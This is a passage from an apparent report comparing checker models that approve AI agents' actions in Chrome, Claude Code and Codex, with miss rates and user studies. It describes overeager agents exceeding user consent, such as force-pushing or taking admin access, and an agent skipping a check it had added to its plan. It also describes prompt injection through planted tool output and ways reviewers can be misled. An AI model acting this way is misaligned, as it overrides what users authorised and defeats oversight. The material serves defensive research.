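Outside services limit what EffectMatch can do. A payment company may process a request but lose the reply. The verdict is then indeterminate, and the system won't automatically send the payment again. If a hotel charges a cancellation fee that wasn't on the approval card, EffectMatch may detect the charge and stop the agent, but it can't reverse the charge. The user would have to ask the hotel for a refund.

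## Automated approvers that read the user's own words

An accurate description of an action helps only if someone compares it with what the user asked for. In Chrome, Claude Code and Codex, a second model now does much of this comparing. All three give that model the user's request, so it doesn't have to rely on the agent's account of the task. They differ in what else the model can read.

### What each checker can read

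| Checker | From the user | About the action | Agent's own messages | Tool output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome's User Alignment Critic | The stated goal | Metadata | No | No unfiltered web content |
| Claude Code's auto mode | Messages and standing project instructions | The exact call and earlier calls | No | No |
| Codex's Auto-review | Messages, in a compact transcript | The exact call and relevant earlier calls | Yes, those the user can see | Yes, where relevant |

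If an agent with the hotel request submits `cancel_booking(id="H-2207")`, a reviewer like Codex's could see from the earlier search results that H-2207 is the hotel, but it would also read any text a stranger had planted in them. A checker like Claude Code's would avoid the planted text but couldn't tell which booking the number belongs to. Whether Chrome's Critic could identify the booking depends on what the metadata contains, and Parker doesn't list the fields.

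The Critic works with Chrome's auto browse feature, which lets an agent operate websites. Google launched the feature on 28 January 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Google Chrome’s AI Agent Can Now Browse Web on Behalf of Users* (2026). The Critic runs after the agent chooses its next step. If it vetoes the step, it sends feedback so that the agent can plan again, and after repeated failures the agent can return control to the user. A variant of the Critic decides whether a new website is relevant to the task before the agent may visit it.

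Parker writes that, besides using the Critic, Chrome requires the agent to get the user's confirmation before it opens certain sensitive sites, such as banks, or signs in with a saved password. The agent should also try to pause before it makes a purchase or sends a message. Neither Parker nor Berschadski, whose August 2026 article describes the same metadata-only design, gives an error rate for the Critic, so it's hard to say how well a checker works with so little information.

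### How auto mode decides

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) presents auto mode as a middle path between approving every step and skipping permission checks altogether. A separate model, which Anthropic calls the classifier, takes over most approvals from the user. Anthropic described the process in March 2026:

1. Claude Code applies fixed rules. Reading files and editing files inside the project need no review, and neither do commands the user has specifically allowed. Very broad permissions, such as one for every Python command, don't count in auto mode.
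2. For any other action, Claude Code gives the classifier the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It removes the agent's messages, the descriptions attached to the calls and everything the tools returned.
3. The classifier gives a quick yes-or-no answer, with instructions to block if in doubt.
4. If that answer is to block, the classifier looks at the same material again and reasons through the decision before giving a final answer.
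5. If it still blocks the action, the agent receives a refusal and an instruction to find a safer way, without trying to get around the block. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code turns to the user.

The classifier's instructions tell it to judge what an action would do. If the agent writes a harmful script to a file and then runs the file, the classifier has to judge the script as well as the short command that starts it. More than 20 default rules describe what to block, including mass deletion, sending internal data outside and switching off logging. Narrow exceptions allow actions such as installing software the project already lists as a requirement.

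The instructions also treat anything the agent decides for itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. For example, "clean up my branches" doesn't authorise deleting a batch of them, and "can we fix this?" is a question, not an instruction to go ahead.

### Why the classifier doesn't read the agent's explanation

An agent can make a persuasive case for a bad action. It might write that the user implicitly approved a deletion earlier, or that it is certain it created the files it is trying to delete. Anthropic removes these messages so that they can't lead the classifier to a wrong decision.

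Tool output is removed to protect the classifier from prompt injection. Suppose a file includes an instruction to send the project's `.env` file, which often contains passwords, to a web address "for validation". The classifier never receives that instruction. Its input shows only that the agent is about to send `.env` to an outside address and that the user didn't ask for this.

Anthropic also tested the classifier with two other inputs. When it received the agent's messages and the tool output as well, it did worse on a set of overeager actions, in which an agent goes beyond what the user would approve. When it received only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked things users had plainly asked for. Anthropic doesn't give figures for either comparison.

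The first result seems to conflict with Kodathala and colleagues' experiment, in which removing the agent's explanation from an approval card barely changed the decisions of 15 models. But those models read a short card, while Anthropic's classifier reads the record of a whole session. Anthropic also added the messages and the tool output at the same time, so the harm may have come from either one or from the extra length. Anthropic suspects that a shorter transcript is easier to read and leaves less room for the agent's framing.

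The card experiment left open what effect the user's request has, because its 15 models always had the request. The second result helps answer this, since taking the request away made the classifier stricter. The user's words seem to have helped mainly by giving the classifier grounds to approve risky actions that the user wanted.

That may not hold for every kind of task. A force push, which overwrites the history of a shared code project, looks dangerous whatever the user said, but cancelling a flight looks ordinary and is wrong only if the user asked to keep the flight. A test made up mostly of dangerous-looking actions would therefore understate how many mistakes an approver can catch by reading the request.

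### What the missing output costs

Without tool output, the classifier often can't determine where a value came from. For example, if the agent tries to stop "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that job, the classifier can't distinguish a name the agent found in a search from one it made up. Anthropic accepts this limitation in return for better protection against injection.

Anthropic says that under the current rules, the classifier blocks a command such as `rm -rf "$VAR"`, which deletes a folder, if nothing in the part of the conversation it can read sets the value of `VAR`. The agent can resubmit the command with the actual path written out, and the classifier can then evaluate it. The classifier also doesn't receive the result when the agent runs a command to check whether a code repository is public, but the user can supply that information in a message.

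Claude Code now looks up some facts itself. Before a command that could discard unsaved work, it checks for such work and passes the result to the classifier. This resembles trusted rendering, since the information comes from software outside the agent. Developers can also attach notes to a tool's result, and the classifier treats these notes as coming from the application. Either method could give an approver the missing fact that H-2207 is the hotel, provided the agent didn't write the note.

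### Auto mode's results in March 2026

Anthropic tested the classifier on three sets of actions. The table shows its errors after the quick first answer and after the full process.

| Test set | Type of error | Quick answer only | Full process |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees' agents | False blocks | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Misses | 6.6% | 17% |
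| 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data outside | Misses | 1.8% | 5.7% |

On the real tool calls, the second look reduced false blocks from about 850 to about 40. But it also approved some dangerous actions that the quick answer had blocked, and the miss rate on overeager actions more than doubled.

The 17% figure comes from about nine misses in only 52 cases, so the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 9% to 30%. The test also includes only overeager actions that somebody noticed, because an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards. The classifier's miss rate may be higher or lower on actions that nobody noticed.

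In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but approved the action based on consent that didn't cover it. For example, a user asks an agent to "Clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed set of code changes), and the agent decides to force-push. The classifier identifies the risk but approves the force-push because the user asked for the cleanup. In other cases, it treated the user's approval of one action as permission for a similar one later.

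The classifier had the user's exact words in these cases but inferred too much from them. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewriting the instructions but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. Other products have similar problems. *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) found that checkers in three coding agents approved most out-of-scope actions when given users' original requests.

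Anthropic calls auto mode, which has a 17% miss rate, a substantial improvement for people who would otherwise skip permission checks, but "arguably a regression" for anyone who reviews every action carefully.

### What has changed since March

The March figures are for an older version of the classifier, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic now lists Sonnet 5 as the default. The classifier also reads CLAUDE.md, a file of standing instructions, so a rule there such as "never force push" applies to both the agent and the classifier.

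The rules on consent are now more explicit. The user can clear many of the classifier's blocks by naming the action and the detail that makes it dangerous. "You can force-push" isn't enough because it doesn't name the branch. An approval normally covers one action, unless the user makes it a standing permission. The user can't clear blocks that come from what Anthropic's configuration guide calls "hard deny" rules. The built-in one covers sending sensitive data outside.

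These rules target the typical miss, but the classifier is a language model interpreting prose instructions and may misapply them. The March version also had a rule against treating general requests as specific permission, but still made that mistake.

The classifier also treats limits such as "don't push" or "wait until I review" as reasons to block. Such a limit lasts until the user lifts it, and the agent can't lift it by deciding that a condition has been met. However, Anthropic warns that the classifier rereads these limits from the transcript at every check, so a limit can be lost when the harness compacts the transcript. Summer Yue's assistant apparently lost her instruction not to delete emails in the same way. For a firm guarantee, Anthropic advises users to write a separate rule that blocks the action before the classifier runs.

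In many sessions, Claude Code now asks Anthropic's server to review actions as part of its ordinary requests to the model. According to the documentation, Claude Code removes tool results from "the classifier requests sent by Claude Code itself", which leaves open whether the server-side check reads them. If the server gives no verdict on an action, Claude Code refuses it.

In a two-week trial of auto mode described in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the safety organisation Apollo Research inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions. Anthropic then gave the classifier more information about its surroundings, such as whether a repository was public, and the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks that Apollo had withheld from Anthropic, the improved classifier caught about half of those the earlier version had missed, but missed about 2% of those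 the earlier version had caught.

In August 2026 Anthropic began making auto mode the default, partly because it had caught far more dangerous commands than 1,053 paid testers did. In one case inside the company, someone asked for read-only access to billing data, and the agent chose a role with full administrative control of the cloud account. The classifier blocked the role because it went well beyond the request.

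### How Codex's Auto-review works

Auto-review handles Codex's requests to act outside its sandbox, such as contacting a new website or editing files elsewhere. OpenAI's *Auto-review* says the reviewing agent receives a compact transcript and the exact action requested. It can also run read-only checks to fill gaps, though it rarely does.

The transcript leaves out the agent's hidden reasoning but includes updates the user could see. *guardian initial feedback / tweaks (#13897)*, a note on a change to Codex's code, says the agent's written justification also stays in the structured request. The reviewer therefore has evidence that auto mode's classifier lacks, but it also reads output that may contain planted text and the agent's argument for the action.

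According to OpenAI, the reviewer can approve even a high-risk action if the user has given enough authorisation. A refusal includes a reason, and the agent must then find a safer approach or ask the user. Codex interrupts the agent's turn after three refusals in a row, or ten among the last 50 reviews in that turn.

A user can override a refusal, but only for one retry of the exact action refused (a form of action binding). The reviewer sees the user's approval when it checks the retry, and can still refuse if its policy doesn't let users authorise that kind of action.

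*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports the following results for a reviewer running on GPT-5.4 Thinking.

| Test | Published result | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Real requests to leave the sandbox, which users had approved | 99.1% approved | 0.9% false blocks |
| Synthetic overeager actions | 90.3% refused | 9.7% misses |
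| Synthetic prompt injections, three kinds of harm | 99.3% refused | 0.7% misses |
| Synthetic prompt injections, all kinds of harm | 90.2% refused | 9.8% misses |
| MonitoringBench, hard version | 96.1% of runs caught | 3.9% of runs missed |

The three kinds of injection were running an attacker's code, stealing secrets and uploading data. The wider set added destructive deletions and tampering with data. Trębacz and colleagues say that the reviewer mostly allowed these extra cases because they weren't serious enough, and that researchers often agreed. If so, some of the 9.8% reflect disagreement about how much harm matters, although a small deletion can still be unauthorised.

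Trębacz and colleagues also give an illustrative example of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 720 needed to leave the sandbox, and the reviewer approved 713. After the seven refusals, the agent found a safer way four times and stopped to ask the user three times. With manual approval, all 720 would have interrupted someone.

Auto-review doesn't check actions that stay inside the sandbox, so it can't stop an agent from making an unwanted change there. In tests, people and automated attackers also misled it into approving commands that the user hadn't authorised. A model that was deliberately hiding its intentions could also write a request that looked harmless. Trębacz and colleagues therefore say Auto-review shouldn't count as a security guarantee or as protection against such a model.

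### Why the two sets of figures don't compare

Auto mode's 17% miss rate on overeager actions is not directly comparable with Auto-review's 9.7%. Anthropic used 52 actions from real sessions, while OpenAI used synthetic cases covering unwanted data transfers, weakened security and irreversible operations. Neither company ran its checker on the other's cases, so the difference could come entirely from how hard the cases were.

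The false-block rates depend on which actions each company counted. Auto-review refused 0.9% of the approved requests that reached it, about twice auto mode's 0.4%. Across all actions in OpenAI's deployment, including those inside the sandbox, the rate was 0.07%, about a sixth of auto mode's. Anthropic describes its 10,000 cases only as real tool calls and doesn't say how many would have bypassed the classifier.

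OpenAI also counted an action as authorised if a user had approved it. Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge that users sometimes approve commands without fully understanding them, so a few of the blocks counted as false may have been correct. On MonitoringBench, a whole run counts as caught if the reviewer would refuse any action in it, which is easier than catching one particular bad action.

One later test did put both products through the same attacks. Anthropic paid Trajectory Labs to run 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each.

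| Agent | Attacks that succeeded without the checker | Attacks that succeeded with it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with recent Claude models | 0.09% | 0% |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.03% | 5.83% |

The difference comes mostly from the agents' own models. Claude resisted nearly every attack even without auto mode, so the classifier had almost nothing to catch. Auto-review had many more attacks to catch, and the attack success rate was about 70% lower with it than with full access. The test is therefore weak evidence of which checker is better. It also left out the safeguards in each company's own browser tools, and OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review soon afterwards.

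### When the request comes from another agent

An agent can delegate part of a task to a subagent, a second agent with its own conversation. In that conversation, the main agent's instruction appears where the user's message would normally be. A checker that looks there for the user's request will instead find the main agent's restatement of it, and may treat anything that follows from that restatement as authorised.

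In the hotel example, the main agent might misread the request and tell a subagent, "Cancel the May trip." Inside the subagent's conversation, cancelling the flight would look like what the user wanted. Removing the agent's explanations wouldn't help, because the checker would mistake the main agent's instruction for the user's request.

Auto mode therefore checks the instruction at the handoff, before the subagent starts. Anthropic explains that the classifier can still recognise the task then as the agent's choice rather than the user's request, but can no longer do so once the subagent is running.

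Anthropic's March article described this check as part of auto mode, but an older edition of Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* documentation says the check requires Claude Code 2.1.178 or later. Earlier versions checked the subagent's actions and its work at the end, but not the instruction at the start.

The current version checks all three. The check at the end is meant to catch a subagent that began with a legitimate task but then followed planted instructions. In March, this check covered only the subagent's actions, but Anthropic now says it also covers the final report. If the classifier finds a problem, the main agent still receives the report, with a security warning at the top. The warning may stop the main agent from acting on bad information, but it can't undo anything the subagent has already done.

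The classifier also reviews messages that agents send each other during a task, although the default rules allow messages between agents working together in the same session. These messages can carry planted text from one agent to the next, as in Peters-Gill and colleagues' experiment.

A handoff check can still approve an instruction that is too vague. "Sort out the trip" might pass because it sounds harmless and fits the user's request, but it omits the user's instruction to keep the flight. The subagent's checker would then have no record of that instruction. A safer design would give that checker the user's original messages, clearly separated from the main agent's instruction, so that it could still block the flight's cancellation.

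## Whether people use the record when they approve

A model acting as approver processes everything in its input, but a person can click "approve" without reading the user's request, or read it and not notice that the action goes against it. Showing human approvers a record of the request is only worthwhile if they catch more actions that conflict with it than they do when they see just the agent's description.

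### The file for the auditor

Hossain and colleagues tested this in November 2026 with tasks like their invoice example. In that example, the user allows the auditor "summary totals only", but instructions planted in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows. The agent then asks to send `report.csv`, which contains those rows.

Eighty volunteers each made 12 decisions, for a total of 960. Half of the proposed actions broke the user's restrictions. Each volunteer used one of four interfaces:

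- a short description of the action
- the action with its exact arguments
- the exact action, the user's original authorisation and a full log in time order
- the Cumulative Consent Ledger, which contains the same facts as the third interface but organises them around the consequence

The ledger quotes the user's authorisation word for word at the top, with the file's history and the exact action side by side below it. Just above the buttons, it connects the history to the action with the words "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows" and a note that sending it would transfer it to the auditor. It doesn't state whether this breaks the restriction. The facts come from a recorder outside the agent.

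| What the approver saw | Unsafe actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Comprehension score | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 s |
| Exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 s |
| Authorisation and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 s |
| Consent Ledger | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 s |

Volunteers with the ledger approved 37 fewer of the 120 unsafe actions than those with the short description, which cut the miss rate by more than half. They also approved seven fewer of the 120 legitimate actions, which raised the false-block rate from 8.3% to 14.2%.

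The benefit of moving from the log to the ledger is uncertain. After adjustment for differences between tasks and people, the ledger lowered unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points, but the 95% interval runs from a fall of 19.7 points to a rise of 3.8. With each interface, volunteers approved 7 of 30 violations that depended on a link across several steps. One sentence may be too short to explain how data passed through several files.

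The even split between safe and unsafe actions also makes the trade-off look better than it would in ordinary use. Suppose an approver sees 1,000 actions, ten of them unauthorised, and makes errors at the same rates as the volunteers. Switching from the short description to the ledger would stop about three more unauthorised actions and block about 58 more legitimate ones. That could be worthwhile for payments or sensitive files, but hardly for every command an agent runs.

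### What the user's words contribute

The study doesn't isolate the effect of showing the user's words, because the third interface added the authorisation and the log together. Either one could have caused the fall in unsafe approvals from 43.3% to 32.5%, or approvers may have needed both, as in the invoice example. Another group that saw the authorisation but not the log would have helped to separate their effects.

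The volunteers were also reviewing tasks that other people had supposedly set, and the first two interfaces didn't show them the restrictions. The result therefore applies more directly to a colleague who approves on the user's behalf than to a user who remembers the request.

Hossain and colleagues tested the contributions of the user's policy and the accumulated history separately, in the software that monitors the agent for the ledger. With everything switched on, the monitor caught 69 of 80 violations that depended on earlier steps. It caught 30 without the policy and 16 without the history. Without the policy, it also raised false alarms on 15 of 120 legitimate actions, up from five. This is good evidence that the user's request adds something a log can't, although people might use the same information less consistently than the software did.

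### A task brief that is always available

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe et al., 2026) measured how well 36 programmers checked a coding agent's work against a clear written brief. Each programmer asked the agent to write short Python functions and could reopen the full brief at any time. In some tasks, the agent's code passed the automatic checks but missed a requirement in the brief. The programmers knew that the automatic checks covered only basic functions.

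They fixed 28 of 71 such defects. In 34 of the 43 cases they missed, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

In 65 of the 71 cases, the programmer did something beyond the compulsory check, but they tested a risk specific to the task in only 40. One function was supposed to subtract refunds from a customer's bill, but the agent's code ignored them. Running the supplied example again, or asking the agent to "check" its work, might not reveal this. Entering a charge and an equal refund would reveal it, because the total should be zero. In five cases, programmers produced a result that exposed the defect but didn't recognise what it meant.

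The programmers fixed 27.8% of the defects in the first round and 51.4% in the second, after they had seen how their earlier solutions performed. Practice may account for some of this improvement. A visible failure also seemed to make them more careful, but perhaps only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a visible one, and 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The 1 of 11 figure comes from just six people, so it is only suggestive.

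Approvers might do better with simpler requests, because it is easier to notice that an agent is about to cancel a flight the user wanted to keep than to find a fault in code. They would still have to work out which part of the request the action might violate.

An interface can do some of that work by listing the requirements separately. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues gave 12 people such a list beside the steps of an agent that had searched the web to answer a question. The list also included the agent's assumptions, and a symbol beside each requirement showed whether the agent had met it. People judged 37 of 48 answers correctly with the list and 35 of 48 without it. When they rejected a wrong answer, they took an average of 230 seconds with the list and 271 without it. But when they accepted a wrong answer, their confidence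 averaged 4.8 out of 7 with the list and 3.6 without it.

The symbols may have contributed to this false confidence. The researchers based them on the agent's own reasoning, so even an accurately stated requirement could get a green tick when the agent wrongly believed it had met it. The Consent Ledger doesn't use ticks and takes its facts from the recorder. An approver could still trust a mistaken consequence statement too much, and Hossain and colleagues say a future study should test this with deliberately wrong statements.

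Sometimes comparing the request with the result wouldn't reveal the problem. In *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), 303 people worked with agents that an attacker had compromised, and only 8.6% noticed the deception. In one task, a hidden note in a candidate's CV biased the agent's hiring recommendation. The user got the recommendation they had asked for, but the evidence behind it was faulty. In another, an email agent secretly sent out private data and deleted the traces. A log outside the agent's control could have exposed this. Warnings worked best when they interrupted the user and were easy to check.

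### One dangerous command in a long session

Anthropic's August 2026 comparison of paid testers with auto mode was much larger. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew someone was evaluating them, but not that the study was about approvals. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The command never ran, so approving it did no harm.

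The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode, which uses a second model as the approver, blocked 937 of the 1,053, or 89%. It allowed only six of the commands that the testers refused, so requiring both approvals would have stopped 943 commands, six more than auto mode alone.

The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. This drop is consistent with approval fatigue, in which people stop reading repeated prompts and approve them out of habit. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people. Testers who clicked through prompts quickly may have been more likely to reach the fiftieth, which would exaggerate the effect.

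The experiment shows that people can approve an obviously dangerous command when they are trying to finish a task and have no particular reason to expect one. It doesn't measure how often developers do this on their own projects. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, where they would lose nothing if a folder was deleted. People protecting their own work might read more carefully, or they might read less carefully because nobody is evaluating them and they may have approved thousands of harmless prompts over several months.

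The experiment also provides little evidence about the value of an independent record. An approver could recognise these commands as dangerous without knowing what the user had asked for, so the test measured whether people read the approval prompt. To measure whether they use the request, researchers would need an action that looks ordinary but violates the request, such as sending `report.csv` to the auditor. Anthropic also doesn't report how often the testers or auto mode wrongly blocked actions in this experiment.

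Data from real sessions supports the same conclusion. Anthropic used a model to grade sessions that its safety system had flagged, and found a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. This data is harder to interpret because users chose their own settings, and those who preferred manual approval may have been doing riskier work. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

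### Approval fatigue and the case for fewer prompts

One objection to showing approvers more is that they already ignore much of what they see. At the median decision times in Hossain and colleagues' study, 50 decisions would take about 14 minutes with short descriptions and 28 minutes with the ledger. Volunteers rated the workload at 27.3 out of 100 with short descriptions and 43.0 with the ledger.

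Users who get too many prompts can turn them off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 reports, the agent's actions had been approved automatically. Uninformative prompts contributed to 31, and some reports had both problems. Anthropic found that 62% of Claude Code users had at some point bypassed permission checks or chosen "don't ask again" for commands. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats a reviewer's attention as limited and argues that sending too many actions for review can make a system less safe. An attacker could exploit this by flooding the reviewer with prompts.

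The usual reply is that people should make fewer, better-organised decisions. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested part of this idea with 113 people from outside the software industry. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the day's stated goals. For instance, the agent might read the user's bank transactions to help with a travel budget, or buy an airport lounge pass.

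One group approved or refused each action. In the second group, a model allowed eight harmless actions and people decided on the other ten, which included all seven that went too far. The third group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" in advance for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something.

| Design | Average number of prompts | Actions beyond the request blocked | Requested actions completed |
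|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 18.0 | 59.6% | 94.1% |
| Model allows some actions | 10.0 | 53.9% | 96.9% |
| User sets rules in advance | 10.9 | 39.6% | High, no exact figure in this comparison |

Reducing the number of prompts didn't by itself make people better at judging them. The second group had eight fewer prompts than the first but blocked slightly fewer of the unrequested actions. Eighteen prompts may be too few to cause much fatigue, so the benefit of fewer prompts might appear only over a longer period.

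The people who set rules did worst. Their rate of blocking unrequested actions was 20.1 percentage points lower than the first group's after adjustment. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most decisions. When the agent later asked, they approved 133 of 199 actions that went beyond the request. Only 15 such actions ran automatically under "allow" rules. Even so, this group felt as much in control as the others.

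Some of these approvals may not have been mistakes. Someone who understands an extra action and agrees to it has authorised it, even if the original request didn't mention it. When asked about every action, 30 of 34 people let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, while only seven let it post publicly that the user was travelling. But the accounts and money were imaginary, so it is hard to know which actions people would have accepted in real life.

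A standing rule such as "ask before spending money" also doesn't describe the current task. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends that permission systems separate what an agent may do from what the user asked for. For example, the approval prompt for the lounge pass could state that the user asked only for a ride to the airport, which would give the approver a specific reason to pause.

### Reviewing plans instead of single actions

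A plan lets a user settle several actions in one decision. Anthropic found that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they see but only 3% of individual permission prompts. This suggests that people engage more with plans, but neither figure measures accuracy. A user may reject a plan to ask for a different design, and most individual commands are probably safe. Plan approval rates also vary between products. *WAYPOINT* (Felder, Cena and Chen, 2026) cites a deployment of another coding system in which engineers approved 82% of plans.

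People can approve plans out of habit too. Felder and colleagues interviewed ten software practitioners. Six described skimming or rushing through plans, and five had accepted plans they didn't fully understand. One said that repeated confirmations had trained them to press "Enter, Enter, Enter, yes, yes, yes".

The researchers then built a review tool that separates a plan's assumptions, decisions and tests, and lets the user comment on each one. Sixteen developers used both this tool and the ordinary plan mode of Claude Code or Codex. With the new tool, they asked for tests or other evidence 20 times, compared with 6 in the ordinary mode, and corrected or added to what the software should do 15 times, compared with 7. But reviewing and revising a plan took an average of 18.0 minutes instead of 8.2, and their scores on a comprehension quiz didn't differ significantly. They were also more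 willing to let the agent carry out the plan with the new tool, which is an improvement only if the plan is sound.

*Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four forms of supervision with 48 people on live websites. Agents took fewer problematic actions under the plan-based forms, but people's ability to intervene once a problem was visible didn't improve as much. People who have already reviewed a plan may therefore still need to see the user's request when a consequential action comes up for approval.

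In Felder and colleagues' study, one developer using an ordinary plan mode tried to build such a comparison into the plan. The developer asked the agent to copy the original ticket into the plan word for word, so that someone could check the finished work against every requirement. The agent added a final step for this check, and the developer accepted the plan. The agent then wrote the code but never did the check.

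## What a request leaves unsaid

A user's request often doesn't contain enough to judge the agent's actions by, though the case for an independent record assumes it does. Suppose a developer called Alex asks an agent to delete the stale experiment files linked to a range of tickets in the team's issue tracker, and some of those files belong to colleagues. An approver with an exact copy of the message still can't tell whether the agent may delete the colleagues' files, because Alex didn't say whose files to delete.

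### Rules missing from the request

*Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested the permission checkers in Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code on tasks like Alex's. Qwen Code's checker, like Claude Code's, doesn't read tool output.

The agents carried out 128 tasks from AmPermBench, a benchmark of routine operations work such as cancelling jobs, restarting services and deleting old files. An answer key defines which objects the agent may change in each task, and an action on any other object counts as out of scope.

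| Checker | Out-of-scope actions approved | Authorised actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 13 of 24 (54%) | 19 of 52 (37%) |
| Codex | 78 of 84 (93%) | 12 of 116 (10%) |
| Qwen Code | 28 of 35 (80%) | 15 of 49 (31%) |

Codex and Qwen Code blocked a larger share of the authorised actions than of the out-of-scope ones. Claude Code did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant for any of the three. The table doesn't reliably show which checker is best, because each one judged only its own agent's actions. The results also vary between runs. In three runs on the same 24 actions, Claude Code's checker missed 13, 10 and 16.

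The checkers did badly mainly because they didn't have the rules. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke only rules that appeared in neither the user's request nor the tool outputs. These rules limited the agent to objects belonging to a particular owner, environment (such as development rather than production) or part of the software. In Alex's case, the answer key allows the agent to delete only Alex's own files.

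It's debatable whether approving such an action is the checker's mistake. A strict checker could refuse anything the user hadn't clearly authorised. But Alex's message fits deleting Alex's files and deleting a colleague's equally well, so a checker that refused one for that reason would have to refuse both.

Naming the target avoided most of the problem. When the request named it directly, at most 3% of requests led an agent to propose an out-of-scope action. When the request gave only a range of tickets and didn't include the word "my", the figure was 31% for Claude Code and Qwen Code and 75% for Codex. Ji and colleagues found a similar effect when they tested vague instructions. When agents acted, they did exactly what the user intended 67.9% of the time if the instruction identified a unique target, and 8.6% if it was as vague as possible about the target.

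### Stronger models and more information

In tests by Yang and colleagues, more capable checkers were no better at working out what the user meant. When the same material went to a stronger model from each company, Codex's misses rose from 77 to 82 out of 84, and Qwen Code's from 25 to 26 out of 35.

Claude Code's misses fell from 10 to 1 out of 24, but only because the stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5, refused to give a verdict in all 197 cases that needed a closer look. Claude Code blocks an action when it gets no verdict. On a separate set of 224 authorised actions, the same refusals raised the number of false blocks from 23 to 134.

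The researchers also had nine models judge 227 of the recorded actions under a common procedure. The models missed 58% of the out-of-scope actions when they saw only the request and the tool calls, 62% when they also saw the tool outputs, and 59% when they received the current details of each object as well, such as its owner. With all this information, false blocks fell from 25% to 16%.

The effect varied by model. The extra information reduced Claude Sonnet 5's miss rate from 80% to 56% but raised GPT-5.6 Luna's from 36% to 53%. Overall, more facts about the files didn't help much, because learning that a file belongs to a colleague gives a checker a reason to block its deletion only if Alex asked the agent to delete Alex's own files.

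### Adding a scope statement

The researchers then added a scope statement to each request. For a file cleanup, it might allow the agent to delete only files in the development environment that belong to Alex and to the authentication software. The statement gave the conditions but didn't list the files. The checkers judged the same recorded actions again.

| Checker | Misses, original request | Misses, with scope statement | False blocks, original request | False blocks, with scope statement |
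|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Codex has a range because the researchers ran its comparison twice. Its fall in false blocks could be due to chance, but the other improvements are too large for that. The statements must have helped the checkers distinguish authorised actions from unauthorised ones, because checkers that had only become more cautious would have blocked more authorised actions, and these blocked fewer.

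The agents also behaved better. When each agent repeated all 128 tasks with the scope statements, none proposed an out-of-scope action in any of the 384 runs. The share of tasks that ended in the correct state rose from 25% to 94% for Claude Code, from 34% to 99% for Codex and from 21% to 49% for Qwen Code. Qwen Code still left many tasks unfinished for other reasons, such as repeatedly trying to write to a memory file it wasn't allowed to change.

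The main caveat is that the statements came from the benchmark's answer key. They contained every rule the researchers used to label the actions, so the results show what a checker can do when someone has filled every gap in the request. A real user would have to know which gaps mattered. Alex might remember to say "only in development" but forget to mention colleagues' files. The researchers didn't test incomplete or mistaken statements.

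A related experiment suggests that filling only some of the gaps may not be enough. In *Intent Contracts*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used three of the benchmark's four kinds of task and clarified only which environment the user meant. In every setup that changed anything, 40% to 49% of the runs that made changes still affected a wrong target. The two experiments used different models, so their results aren't directly comparable. Wang, Zhu and colleagues also note that their 96 prompts come from just 16 templates, which is a reason to interpret a perfect score on this benchmark cautiously.

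Other tests also found that explicit limits help, though by varying amounts. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) removed a paragraph describing the user's consent from 76 prompts and left the rest of each prompt unchanged. In Claude Code, the share of runs in which the agent did something out of scope rose from 0% to 17.1% with one model, and from 3.9% to 15.8% with Claude Sonnet 4.6. In a larger set of prompts that also varied in other ways, the increase for the first model was 2.6 percentage points instead of 17.1.

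*Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* (Beno, 2026) found that examples help models judge what violates a company policy. Models that detected roughly 80% to 90% of violations from a definition of each rule detected more than 95% when the prompt included examples, and they raised fewer false alarms.

The 384 reruns also can't show what the checkers would have allowed, because no out-of-scope action reached them. Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ajar*, describe a way to find out. Their program generates tool calls that a task doesn't need and asks the checker about each one, even if no agent ever proposed it. It reports two scores:

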